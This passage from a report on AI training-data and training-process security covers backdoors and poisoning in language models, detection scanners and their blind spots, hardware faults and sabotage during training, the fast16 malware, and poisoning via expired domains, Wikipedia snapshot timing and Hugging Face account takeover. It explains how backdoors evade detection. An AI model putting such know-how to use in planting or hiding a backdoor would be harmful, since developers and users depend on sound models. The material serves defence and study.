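The rate is about six times the 0.00016% in the largest gibberish experiment, and would amount to 2.6 million tokens in that experiment's dataset. But the two results measure different things. A false claim about a treatment competes with true statements about it, so more clean text may well dilute the false claim. A rare trigger largely avoids this problem. The false claim can also harm anyone who asks about the subject, whereas the gibberish backdoor does nothing until someone supplies the phrase.

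The team's proposed defence checks the model's output, rather than its training data, against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of relationships between things such as drugs and diseases. It caught 91.9% of the harmful content. Because it examines the output, it can catch a false statement whether it came from an adversary, an honest mistake on the web or a hallucination by the model. The method needs an established body of facts, which many subjects outside medicine lack. It would also do little against a backdoor that makes a model run a command.

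### Searching the data and the finished model

A developer can look for the poison before training. Long runs of random tokens stand out, so statistical filtering might well remove them, but a strict filter would also discard harmless pages because the web contains plenty of strange text. The poisoned documents in *Agentic Backdoors* included ordinary prose with no fixed format to search for. Checksums don't help if the poison was already on a page when the developer collected it.

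After training, the developer can search the model itself for backdoors. A scanner from Microsoft does this by using the fact that models tend to memorise parts of their training data. It has the model generate text freely, looks for recurring phrases, and ranks them by how strongly they affect the model's output and internal attention. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The largest model had 14 billion parameters. The same review warns that the scanner may miss triggers that vary or depend on context, and that it offers no guarantee.

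*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a backdoor that responded to people who seemed obsessed with a fictional series. Only one of the 512 texts that the model generated freely related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. The trigger was a manner of writing, so the model had no fixed phrase to repeat.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, found that a program could pick out part of a trigger phrase from a fine-tuned model's parameters without running the model. But when an adversary knew about the method and controlled the fine-tuning, the program recovered the trigger in none of 16 models. An outsider who only contributes documents lacks that control, so this failure is less relevant to poisoning than to buying a model from an untrustworthy supplier.

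*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) examined models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters that had learned during pretraining to switch language after a trigger. It identified the ten attention heads (components that pass information between words) most involved in processing the trigger, and the ten most involved in choosing the output language. Three to six heads were on both lists. Because the backdoor largely reuses parts that the model needs anyway, a defender may know where to start looking, but switching those parts off could damage normal behaviour.

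### When a backdoor cannot feasibly be found

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that no practical test can find certain backdoors. The adversary is a company that trains models for customers, such as a bank that wants a model to decide on loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key that lets it turn any refusal into an approval by slightly changing the application.

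One of their constructions uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The company builds a signature check into the model and has the model change its answer when the input carries a valid signature. To find even one input on which this model differs from the original, a tester would have to forge a signature, which cryptographers consider infeasible. This guarantee applies to testers who can only submit inputs and see answers.

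A stronger construction stays hidden even if the customer inspects every parameter and all the training data. The company runs the agreed training program on the customer's own data and tampers only with the program's random numbers. The altered numbers look like ordinary random numbers to anyone without the key. The proof covers two simple kinds of model, one of them a neural network with a single hidden layer. It assumes that no efficient program can solve certain mathematical problems.

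The proof therefore concerns an adversary who does the training, not someone who can only post documents on the web. Goldwasser and colleagues think backdoors made by data poisoning would probably be detectable, because known defences can find the statistical traces they leave.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a related limit on poisoning. Suppose the adversary can convey the rule for what counts as a trigger only through labelled training examples. Training on those examples produces a model that can tell triggers from other inputs, so a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and reconstruct the rule. If a rule is too hard for the defender to learn this way, the poisoned model cannot learn it either.

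Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Both the attack and the reconstruction worked when the secret rule was easy, but did no better than chance when it was cryptographically hard.

However, the defender needs examples of inputs that set off the backdoor. The proof provides no method for finding them or for detecting that a backdoor exists. For a fixed phrase, a single confirmed example might be almost enough, and the developer could then block the phrase or train the model to ignore it. Recovery may be quick once someone finds the trigger, but the model could be in use for a long time before then.

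### Why more poison would not help

The *SilentCall* experiments also tested how much clean data the adversary needs. The model learned from clean examples to behave normally when the trigger was absent. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the researchers could detect the backdoor without knowing the trigger. An adversary who replaced the whole dataset would therefore still need mostly normal text to keep the backdoor hidden, which would amount to subtle corruption with much more work. Even raising the poisoning rate to 50% by adding poisoned documents to the largest dataset in the 2025 study would take another 260 billion tokens, about 600,000 times as many as the 250 documents contained.

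Withholding training data cannot plant a backdoor. For an adversary who wants a hidden, targeted effect, these experiments count clearly against the claim that blunter methods are simpler and more effective. They don't count against it for an adversary who just wants the model to be useless, because the models in the 2025 study wrote normally until the trigger phrase appeared. Anyone who never entered the phrase would have had a working model.

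## Errors introduced during computation: faulty chips, a ByteDance intern and fast16

The false records and backdoors described so far all reach a model through its training data. Mistakes in the long calculation that trains a model can also spoil it, even when the data are sound. The cause may be a defective chip or a person who has changed the program. A checksum of the stored data would still match, because the data are unchanged.

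### Chips that give wrong answers without warning

Silent data corruption occurs when hardware computes a wrong result and gives no sign of failure. The cause is often a defect that shows only under certain conditions, such as high temperature or heavy load. Computers protect stored numbers with error-correcting codes, which add redundant bits that let the machine detect and repair small errors. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) points out that these codes do not cover errors that arise during the arithmetic itself.

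Such defects are rare, but training a large language model can use more than 10,000 chips for weeks. Meta attributed six interruptions during 54 days of training to silent data corruption, and Google estimated that one such event occurred every week or two while it trained its Gemini models (both cited in Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*).

Most earlier research simulated these faults. Ma and colleagues instead borrowed 15 servers that a cloud provider had withdrawn because they gave wrong results. Some had passed the same tests before customers used them for training. The researchers paired each faulty server with a healthy one and trained identical models on both. Even healthy servers can give results that differ in the last digits, because rounding depends on the order in which numbers are added. The researchers therefore fixed the order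 of every operation and confirmed that all the healthy servers then gave exactly the same results, so any difference within a pair had to come from the faulty hardware.

The researchers first compared the results of each part of the model's calculation with the correct values, which they copied over the wrong ones each time so that errors could not build up. On the worst server, 2.9% of the values in one part of the calculation were wrong. On another, it was about four in a billion, and three servers made no errors in this test. The errors came in bursts, and a wrong value could differ from the right one by a factor of more than 100.

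The researchers then let errors build up within a single training step and measured their effect on the gradient:

relative error = size of (faulty gradient − correct gradient) ÷ size of correct gradient

The largest relative error in any step on any server was 5.1%. On twelve of the 15 servers, it never reached 2%.

Finally, Ma and colleagues let errors accumulate over 2,500 steps of training a model with 8 billion parameters. The training loss stayed almost identical to that on the healthy servers, but the parameters drifted steadily away from the correct ones. One server made no errors for the first 450 steps, and then its model began to drift too. The parameters drifted at about the same rate on most servers, although some servers made errors far more often than others. The researchers infer that the errors mainly trigger the drift. Once two copies of a model differ slightly, each computes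 its next gradient from different parameters, so the copies can keep moving apart without further errors.

Faulty chips can change a model's parameters without making it worse. The researchers also fine-tuned an existing language model, Mistral 7B, on six sets of multiple-choice questions. On one of them, a reading test called CosmosQA, the model from the healthy server scored 90.8%, and most models from faulty servers came within about a point of that. Shuffling the training data into a different order changed 6.7% of the answers, and these models' answers differed from the healthy model's no more often than that.

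The exception was one faulty server where the loss jumped near the end of fine-tuning. The resulting model scored 0% on the reading test, compared with 56% before any fine-tuning. Models on other servers recovered from similar jumps in the middle of fine-tuning, so the timing of the error seems to have mattered as much as its size.

### Why most of these errors do little harm

Part of the explanation is how computers store numbers. The format used here has one bit for the sign, eight for an exponent and seven for a fraction. Flipping a fraction bit changes the value by at most half. Flipping an exponent bit multiplies or divides the value by a power of two, which is 2 for the lowest exponent bit, 256 for the fourth lowest and about 4 billion for the sixth lowest.

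Altenbernd and colleagues tested each bit position by flipping bits during the training of a small language model, in one randomly chosen step out of every ten. After 1,000 steps, flips in the sign or the fraction had made no noticeable difference to the model's loss. Flips in the exponent raised the loss measurably only from the fourth-lowest bit upwards. Flips in the highest three exponent bits produced "not a number", the marker for a calculation with no valid result.

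The damage also depended on the stage of the training step in which a fault occurred. Each step has a forward pass, which computes the model's answers, and a backward pass, which computes the gradient. Altenbernd and colleagues found that faults in the backward pass caused nearly all the lasting damage. However, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *TrainSDC* that forward-pass faults also caused persistent deviations if they struck the calculations that determine how strongly each word in a text bears on the others. Both teams injected artificial faults into fairly small models, so the disagreement may come from their choice of models or faults.

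In large training runs, many machines process different examples simultaneously, then average their gradients. If one machine in 1,000 computes a gradient that is off by 5%, the average changes by roughly 0.005%. But averaging does not protect against extreme values. Altenbernd and colleagues saw gradients grow from a typical size of about 2 to as much as 10¹⁹. A single "not a number" value makes the whole average invalid. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* that one corrupted gradient can contaminate the update on every machine, and that averaging makes it hard to tell which machine was at fault.

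Accidental faults therefore resemble the random labels that Rolnick and colleagues added to their images. Most are too small or too scattered to matter, and the extreme ones tend to be noticed. Someone who introduces errors on purpose can choose their size, timing and direction, so the mild effects of faulty chips are a poor guide to how much harm a saboteur could do.

### Repeating the calculation on another machine

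Watching the loss is the easiest way to look for faults, but it is unreliable. One of the servers that Ma and colleagues studied corrupted its gradients throughout training, but its loss was identical to the healthy server's.

They also tried adding a checksum to each matrix multiplication, the operation that takes up much of training. Multiplying a grid of numbers A by a grid B gives a grid C. The sum of each row of C should equal what the computer gets by first adding up the rows of B and then multiplying A by those totals:

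A = (1 2 / 3 4), B = (5 6 / 7 8), C = (19 22 / 43 50)

row sums of C: 41 and 93

row sums of B: 11 and 15, and A times these: 1×11 + 2×15 = 41 and 3×11 + 4×15 = 93

If a chip returned 23 in place of 22, the first sum would be 42 and the check would fail. The check takes much less computation than repeating the whole multiplication. But computers round their results, so it has to tolerate small differences, and it cannot detect errors outside the multiplication. It flagged frequent errors on one faulty server and few or none on the others. Altenbernd and colleagues take this as a sign that the faults in that study lay mostly outside the multiplication units.

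Ma and colleagues conclude that repeating the calculation is probably the most reliable check. They suggest adding one spare machine that, at each step, repeats the work of one of the regular machines and compares the two gradients. Google did something similar for Gemini, replaying calculations on additional hardware to find faulty chips. The operations must run in a fixed order, or harmless rounding differences would set off false alarms. The repeat should also run on a different machine, because a chip with a permanent defect may make the same mistake twice.

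If each check catches an intermittent fault with probability p, and the checks are independent, the chance that n checks all miss it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a machine makes an error in one step out of ten, the rate in the experiments of Altenbernd and colleagues, and that repeating a bad step always exposes the error. Each check then has a probability of p = 0.1 of catching the fault. Ten checks miss it 35% of the time, and it takes 44 to bring the chance of missing it below 1%.

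| Chance that one check catches the fault | Missed by 10 checks | Missed by 100 checks | Checks needed to catch it 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 35% | 0.003% | 44 |
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 37% | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 90% | 4,603 |

For small p, the number in the last column is about 4.6 ÷ p, so a fault that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as many checks to find.

Suppose there are 100 regular machines, and at each step the spare machine repeats the work of one chosen at random. On average, it checks the faulty machine in one step out of 100. If that machine makes an error in one step out of ten, the chance of catching it at any given step is 1 in 1,000. Over 2,500 steps, the fault would still have about an 8% chance of going undetected. The spare adds only about 1% to the hardware, whereas repeating all the work would double it.

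Real faults break the assumption of independence. The server that made no errors for 450 steps would have passed 450 checks in a row. Checking can even suppress the fault. When Ma and colleagues compared results after every part of the calculation, one server very rarely made errors, but when they compared only once per step, its gradients were wrong at every step. The frequent comparisons had left the chips less busy, and the defect appeared under load. A short test on an idle machine may therefore be a poor guide to how it behaves during training.

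More selective checks can help. Altenbernd and colleagues look for signs of a harmful update and, when they find them, repeat only the most recent step. This works because an intermittent fault will probably not recur immediately. Xia and colleagues repeat only the most vulnerable part of the calculation and monitor the rest. They report that this kept training close to normal under injected faults and added between 1.65% and 6.76% to the running time. Both approaches assume that we know what harmful faults look like, which is reasonable for defective chips but less reasonable for a saboteur, who could read the same papers and try to avoid those signs.

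### Returning to a saved checkpoint

If a wrong update has already changed the model, repeating the latest step is not enough. Developers regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of the parameters and whatever else they need to resume training. To recover, they stop the run, remove the faulty machine, load a checkpoint from before the error and repeat the lost steps. Wan and colleagues say developers typically save a checkpoint every 30 minutes or every 100 training steps, and describe a ByteDance system that saves one at every step while slowing training by less than 0.9%.

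Finding the faulty machine can take longer than repeating the lost work. In one case at ByteDance, the engineers needed more than eight hours of stress testing, because the error depended on the type of data and did not recur reliably. To save time, their system now removes a whole group of suspected machines when it cannot identify the faulty one, and continues with replacements.

A checkpoint is useful only if it predates the error. If the developer saves one every 100 steps and notices a fault at once, they have to redo at most 100 steps. If the fault goes unnoticed for 5,000 steps, the last 50 checkpoints contain its effects, and the developer needs to have kept an older one. The training loss may look normal for a long time after the fault, so the developer may not know how far back to go. The training data are still intact, though, so the developer doesn't have to separate true records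 from false ones before restarting.

### The ByteDance intern

In October 2024, ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern that August for interfering with AI model training. In a statement quoted by Futurism, the company said the intern had "maliciously interfered with the model training tasks" of a research project, but had not affected commercial projects or the company's large models.

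By then, much more dramatic versions were circulating on Chinese social media, including a rumour that the intern had disrupted 8,000 GPUs, the chips that do most of the computation in training. ByteDance called that rumour inaccurate, according to Computing's *ByteDance fires intern for sabotage of AI project*. Quinn's *ByteDance Sacks Intern After AI Interference* reports that the company also denied that the damage ran to tens of millions. The BBC's *TikTok owner sacks intern for sabotaging AI project* quotes the company as saying that the claims "contain some exaggerations and inaccuracies". ByteDance had an obvious interest in playing down the damage, but that is not evidence for the rumours.

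The following month, ByteDance sued the former intern in Beijing. According to TechNode (2024), the company accused the intern of tampering with code in June and July 2024 out of dissatisfaction with how it allocated resources. It sought 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m* (Wang and Jin) reports that a district court had agreed to hear the suit, which does not mean it found the claims true. The damages figure is ByteDance's own claim, not an independent estimate of its loss.

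The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024) describes an attack on the infrastructure for training large language models, but ByteDance had said in October that its large models were not involved. The research project may have shared machines or software with other work, which would explain the discrepancy, but no public statement confirms this.

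In its account, the company did not specify what the altered code did. It could have crashed training runs, slowed them down or quietly corrupted the resulting models. These are very different kinds of attack, and more specific accounts of the technique remain rumour, so the incident is weak evidence on whether blunt methods work better than subtle ones. If the allegations are true, it does illustrate the advantage of access, because the adversary was a temporary employee who could change code that the project relied on and didn't need to plant anything in the training data.

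Altered code also defeats the simplest form of repeated calculation, because a second machine running the same altered program will reproduce the wrong result exactly. The check has to use a trusted copy of the program as well as a different machine. Developers can compare the code with an earlier approved version or verify its checksum, as they would for stored data.

ByteDance's engineers use a related check for honest mistakes. Wan and colleagues report that after changing the code, the engineers sometimes go back several steps and confirm that the new version produces exactly the same losses as the old one. This would also expose a malicious change if it affected those steps and the old version was clean. However, many legitimate changes are supposed to alter the results, which makes an exact comparison impossible. The engineers also restarted training jobs 9,582 times over three months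 to adjust code or data, so a saboteur's edit would be one among thousands.

When training goes wrong, the symptoms may not reveal the cause either. In one month, ByteDance's largest jobs produced "not a number" four times. Engineers traced three to infrastructure and one to users' code. Wan and colleagues note that problematic data can also cause it. The company's system can return to an earlier version of the code to test whether a recent change is to blame. If it is, going back to the earlier version also repairs much of the damage.

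### fast16

The clearest known case of deliberate, subtle errors in computation comes from outside machine learning. SentinelLABS's *fast16*, published in April 2026 by researchers at the security company SentinelOne, describes sabotage software whose main components date from 2005. The software targeted programs that engineers and physicists use to simulate physical processes, and made them return wrong numbers.

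Fast16 changed the target program in the computer's memory as the machine read it from disk, so the file on disk would probably still have matched a checksum taken from a clean computer. SentinelLABS found that fast16 contained 101 rules for identifying particular pieces of code, and a block of injected arithmetic that scaled the program's results. The researchers compared the rules with a large collection of software from that period, and fewer than ten files matched two or more of them. The strongest matches were three engineering packages, including LS-DYNA, which simulates events such as crashes and explosions.

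A later analysis, Symantec's *Fast16*, confirmed that LS-DYNA and a second simulator, AUTODYN, were targets. It found that the tampering began only in full-scale simulations of high explosives, and only once the simulated material had become extremely dense. Symantec says uranium reaches such a density only when explosives compress it in a nuclear weapon, and concludes that the software was meant to disrupt weapons research.

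SentinelLABS describes the errors as small but systematic. Symantec says they started small and grew. The software gradually reduced the simulated pressure as the density rose, in one version towards 1% of the true value. A gradual drop could pass for real physical behaviour, while a sudden one would have looked like a fault. Systematic errors are also more harmful than random ones of the same size, because averaging repeated simulations does not cancel them and makes the wrong answer look more reliable.

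Fast16's developers had to know which programs the victims used, how those programs represented explosives and pressure, and which versions were installed. Symantec found separate rules for up to ten versions, which suggests that someone followed the victims' software updates over several years. Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine*, an independent analysis of the injected arithmetic, argues that such an attack is almost impossible without knowing nearly every internal detail of the target system.

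Fast16 also needed access to many machines, because a scientist who repeated the calculation on a clean computer would have got a different answer, exposing the sabotage. It therefore spread to other computers on the same network, so a colleague who repeated the simulation at the next desk would probably have got the same wrong answer.

Spreading reduces p in the earlier formula. If every machine available for checking carries the same sabotage, p is 0 and (1 − p)ⁿ is 1, however large n is. Small test runs would not have caught the tampering either, because it began only in full-scale simulations. Running the full calculation once on a separate computer with its own copy of the program could be more useful than a thousand checks inside the network.

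### Twenty years without a public description

Several features helped fast16 stay obscure. Its developers built it to stay within the target's network, so outsiders would have seen few copies. It did not spread to computers where it found certain security products. It also left nearly all programs alone, so a computer that never ran one of the targeted simulations would have shown no wrong results.

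Even when a copy became available, few people had reason to examine it. Somebody uploaded the main component to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus programs, almost a decade before SentinelLABS published its report. Only one of those programs flags the file as malicious, and with limited confidence. The name fast16 had also appeared in material that a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked from the US National Security Agency in 2017. The leak included instructions for the agency's operators on what to do if they found certain software on a computer they had broken into, and the advice for fast16 was "Nothing to see here – carry on".

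That entry is the main public evidence about who was responsible. In *Fast16*, Paganini (2026) takes it as a sign that the United States may have developed the software, and links the operation to tensions with Iran. The list shows that the agency's operators had reason to recognise fast16 and leave it alone, which they might do for an ally's tool as well as their own. SentinelLABS attributes the software to a well-resourced state programme without naming the state, and nobody has publicly confirmed who the victims were.

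The effect is just as uncertain. Reversemode thinks that the operation probably succeeded, but offers no evidence of a failed design or a delayed project. Symantec says it is unclear how the users reacted, but that an expert might have noticed inconsistencies, because fast16 changed some values and left related ones alone. It also found that the developers seem to have added rules for an older version of a simulator after those for a newer one. One reading is that the users noticed something odd, went back to the older version and found the same problem there. If so, fast16 was less subtle in practice than its design suggests. The victims could have noticed the sabotage even though no public description of it appeared for two decades, since a secret weapons programme would have been unlikely to announce it.

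fast16 shows how much work subtle corruption can require. An attacker with the same control over the victims' computers could have deleted the simulation programs and their results without understanding any of the physics, though the victims would have noticed and might have restored their files from backups. It is impossible to say whether years of unreliable results did more harm than a sudden loss would have without knowing what happened to the victims' work.

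Recovery would have been laborious but not technically difficult. The descriptions of the simulated devices were still sound, so the victims could have rerun the calculations on clean machines. It would have been harder to work out which earlier decisions had relied on wrong numbers.

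## Replacing the images behind expired web addresses

Fast16 had to run on its victims' computers, but an adversary may be able to replace training images without any access to the victim's systems. Many large image datasets are just lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the images separately. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that anyone could buy control of a small part of such a dataset for less than $60 a year.

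### Lists of addresses

Each entry in such a list pairs an image's address with a caption, usually text that a program copied from the same web page. Publishing the images themselves would be expensive and legally risky. The images listed in LAION-5B, about five billion of them, would fill several hundred terabytes, and many belong to other people or have other people in them.

The maintainer who compiles the list of image addresses and the developer who downloads the images visit the same address at different times, sometimes years apart. The researchers call an attack that exploits this gap "split-view poisoning" because the two may see different pictures.

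A web address consists of a domain name, which identifies the site, and a path to a particular file. The holder of a domain name leases it, and if they stop renewing the lease, anyone else can take it over. Every request for a file on that domain then goes to the new holder's server, which can return whatever the new holder likes. Encrypted connections don't prevent this, because a security certificate shows who controls a domain now, not whether it has changed hands. The researchers obtained valid certificates for the domains they bought.

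The buyer's power stops there. They can't add addresses to the list or change its captions.

### What $60 or $1,000 could buy

Carlini and colleagues examined ten datasets. They looked up every domain in May and August 2022, each time from two data centres, and counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups failed to find it. They left out domains that speculators had already taken, which are often slow and expensive to buy. The last column of the table gives the minimum share of images that an adversary could have controlled for $1,000 by first buying the domains that offered the most images per dollar.

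| Dataset | Released | Images (millions) | On expired domains | Could be bought for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.61% |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | 0.17% |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | 0.12% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% |
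| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 1,272 | 0.37% | 0.02% |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 2,266 | 0.55% | 0.02% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% |

The researchers estimated that controlling 0.01% of a dataset would cost less than $60 a year at July 2023 prices. In LAION-400M, that share is about 41,000 images. Spending $1,000, about 17 times as much, would have bought only about five times as many images, because a buyer would start with the domains that offer the most images per dollar. Even an adversary with unlimited money could not have replaced more than 0.71% of LAION-400M by buying expired domains, because the rest of its images were on domains that had not expired.

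Older lists tend to be more exposed because more of their domains have had time to lapse, but new ones can be vulnerable too. On the day COYO-700M was released, an adversary could have bought expired domains hosting 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000. Its maintainers had taken nearly a year to collect the addresses, and some domains had expired in the meantime.

### Whether so small a share does any harm

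As with the 250 poisoned documents, changing a tiny share of the data can be enough for a narrow aim. The researchers tested this on their own copy of LAION-400M, using a type of model that learns to match pictures with text. They tried to make the model put one particular picture in a wrong class, such as "apple". They chose 1,000 captions containing that word, all attached to images on domains within a $1,000 budget, and replaced all of those images with the chosen picture. This changed 0.00025% of the dataset, and the attack succeeded for six of the ten pictures they tried. In a second test, they tried to make a filter for sexual content reject harmless pictures, and succeeded with nine out of ten. All twenty attempts shared one training run, so at most 20,000 images were replaced, or about 0.005% of the dataset.

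The replacement pictures did not need to resemble the originals, because nobody looks through 400 million images by hand. The attack also required none of the calculation that Koh and colleagues used to create false emails or that Xu and colleagues used to add faint noise to photographs. This supports the claim that replacement is simpler. However, the adversary replaced whole files in only a very small part of the dataset, so the overall change was as small as in most subtle attacks. If they had replaced a large part, the developer would probably have noticed that the model no longer worked.

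### What the researchers did with their domains

Carlini and colleagues bought six domains from each dataset but did not poison anyone's data. Their server answered every image request with the standard "not found" error, so users received no image, just as they would from an expired domain. A page on each site explained the study and offered to return the domain to its former owner.

The researchers used the server's records to estimate how many people were still downloading the datasets. The server received about 15 million requests a month, many of them from search engines and other visitors with no interest in the datasets. So the researchers counted a download only if a single internet address requested at least 90% of a dataset's images on their six domains, including some from each. They counted more than 800 over six months. Anyone who had downloaded the images before the researchers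 bought the domains would have been safe.

To see whether anyone had already carried out the attack, they also searched for domains that had changed hands and now served different images. In CC-3M they found one, whose new holder answered every image request with an advertisement. In LAION-400M they checked a few thousand domains and found nothing malicious. This is weak reassurance, because about 183 million of the 408 million images had changed in some way by August 2022, almost all presumably for innocent reasons, and a few thousand malicious replacements would be hard to find among them.

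A victim who identified a malicious domain could clean the dataset more easily than most victims of poisoning. The dataset lists each image's web address, so the victim could delete every image from that domain at once. They would still have to retrain any model trained on those images.

### Edits to Wikipedia just before a snapshot

The study's other attack needs only a few minutes of control over a page. Wikipedia forbids programs from crawling its live site, so developers train on snapshots, complete copies of the encyclopedia that it publishes twice a month. Anyone can insert a false statement into an article, and volunteers usually remove it. But if the snapshot program copies the article before they do, the statement stays in that snapshot permanently.

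Copying English Wikipedia takes nearly a day. The program works through the articles in a fixed order and at a steady pace, so the timing of earlier snapshots shows roughly when it will reach each article. The researchers could predict this to within about an hour on average. Volunteers reverse about half of bad edits within five minutes, but about 32% last more than an hour. An edit gets into the snapshot if two things go right for the adversary:

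chance of success = chance that the edit comes before the copy × chance that nobody reverses it before the copy

An earlier edit is more likely to be made before the snapshot, but also more likely to be reverted before then. With the best timing, the researchers estimated a success rate of 6.5%. They describe this as the share of Wikipedia that an adversary could poison, but that would require editing every article, which they acknowledge Wikipedia's editing limits and bans would probably prevent. The figure is more useful as the odds for a single edit. At that rate, an adversary who wanted 250 false passages in a snapshot would need about 3,800 edits, which volunteers might well notice. However, the estimate is deliberately cautious and assumes only one attempt per article.

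The researchers repeated the analysis for 35 other languages. The adversary had better odds in 22 of them than in English, with a median of 8.2% and a maximum of 25.3%. Smaller Wikipedias take less time to copy and change less between snapshots, which makes the timing easier to predict. The researchers made no edits and used only the public record of past ones.

Subtlety helps an adversary more on Wikipedia than on an expired domain, because volunteers read the articles and a plausible falsehood is likely to last longer than obvious vandalism. The 6.5% may understate the odds for plausible falsehoods, because the researchers measured survival times only for edits that someone eventually reversed.

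Carlini and colleagues proposed two defences. Wikipedia could copy its articles in random order over 24 hours, so an adversary would no longer know when to make an edit. Bad edits last 2.5 hours on average, so this would protect about 90% of articles from an edit at a random moment (1 − 2.5/24). Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot for a day and apply the corrections that trusted editors make in that time. The researchers estimated that this would remove 90% of bad edits instead of 50%. Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness before the study came out. In May 2025, the NSA guidance still described the snapshots as taken at known times.

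### What a checksum can prove

The researchers recommend that the maintainer of an image list record a checksum for every image when adding it, and that the developer discard any downloaded file that does not match its checksum. They suggest a function such as SHA-256, because nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same SHA-256 checksum. The check rejects an image with one invisibly altered pixel as well as a completely different picture, so an adversary gains nothing by making the change subtle. Even without the check, a subtle change has little advantage, since nobody compares the images with the originals.

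Subtle changes become useful to an adversary again when a check tolerates small differences. COYO-700M came with perceptual hashes, codes designed to stay the same when someone resizes or recompresses an image. An adversary can exploit that tolerance by adjusting a harmful image until its hash matches the original's.

As with the hundred readings, a checksum doesn't help if someone computes it from data that are already false. Suppose a maintainer finds an image in January, an adversary buys the domain and replaces the image in June, and the maintainer computes the checksum in December. The checksum will match the adversary's image. Similarly, a checksum of a Wikipedia snapshot that contains a false statement would only confirm that the statement had arrived intact. Statistical filtering might catch some of these false data, but it has the weaknesses that Koh and colleagues found.

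A checksum can reveal a replaced image only if it covers the image itself and someone checks it. LAION-5B offered a version with checksums of each address and caption but not of the image, so they would still have matched after a replacement. PubFig and FaceScrub had checksums for their images, but only one of the six most popular programs for downloading each dataset could verify them.

An adversary who can edit the list can also replace the checksums, but they can't forge the maintainer's digital signature. If the maintainer signs the list, developers can confirm that it is exactly the list the maintainer approved. The signature does not show that the maintainer was honest or well informed, and it offers no protection if someone steals the maintainer's secret key.

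### The price of a strict check

Websites often crop, resize or recompress their pictures, which changes the checksum. In 2023, the researchers compared the images in CC-3M with copies they had downloaded in 2018. Of the original 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million of those matched. A developer who enforced the check would therefore discard 62% of the available images to guard against replacements on expired domains, which had hosted only about 1% of the dataset. This would remove far more training data than an adversary could withhold by buying $1,000 worth of domains.

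This helps explain why the response was only partial. After the researchers contacted them, the maintainers of six datasets began publishing SHA-256 checksums of their images. The six were CC-3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three larger LAION lists in the table. The researchers also gave img2dataset, the program behind about three-quarters of the requests to their domains, an option to verify the checksums. According to the researchers, LAION-400M's maintainers made its checksums optional because many people prefer an accurate model to a secure one. Three more large datasets appeared after the study first came out, none with checksums of the content.

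The reviewers who accepted the paper for a security conference complained that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing and reveals no fundamental flaw in those checks. Carlini and colleagues replied that such checks were missing from "every large scale dataset ever released in the last decade". The reviewers have a point about novelty, but novelty would not matter to an adversary.

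### Taking over a name

An adversary who controls the files behind 0.01% of a dataset's web addresses can replace only that fraction of the data. Taking over the name that developers use to download a dataset would let the adversary replace all of it.

*Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) demonstrated this with finished models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets. Programs fetch a model from the site using its owner's account name and the model's name. After an owner deleted an account, anyone could register the same account name and upload a different model under the old model's name.

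Researchers registered abandoned account names whose models Google's and Microsoft's cloud services still offered to customers. Both services then deployed the researchers' replacement models, which contained code that gave the researchers access to the computing environment where the models ran. The researchers removed the code after the demonstration. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models whose names anyone could claim.

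If the original owner deleted the account, the model is unavailable until someone claims the name, so users may notice a takeover. They are less likely to notice if the owner first transferred the model to another account, because Hugging Face then redirects requests from the old name to the new one. Once the old account is gone and a stranger registers its name, the stranger's model takes priority over the redirect, and users see no interruption.

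This was a demonstration, not a known attack, and it involved models rather than training data. Hugging Face also hosts datasets under account names, so the same method might let someone replace an entire dataset by opening an account, but only if the owner had abandoned the name. Saraf and Balassiano did not test this. Google now scans daily for models whose owners have disappeared and blocks their deployment, though the researchers wrote that the wider risk remained.

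They advise developers to request one exact version of a model instead of whatever the name currently leads to. Hugging Face stores models with Git, a system for tracking changes to files, which identifies each version by a code it computes from the contents. The code works much like a checksum, so a stranger's upload would have a different one. Developers can also keep their own verified copy, which also protects them if the original disappears.

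### The 2025 guidance

Much of this advice became official in May 2025, when the US cybersecurity agency CISA released *AI Data Security*, a guide it wrote with the NSA and others. CISA's announcement, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), encouraged defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to read the guide. The guide treats both of the 2023 attacks as realistic threats, even from adversaries with few resources.

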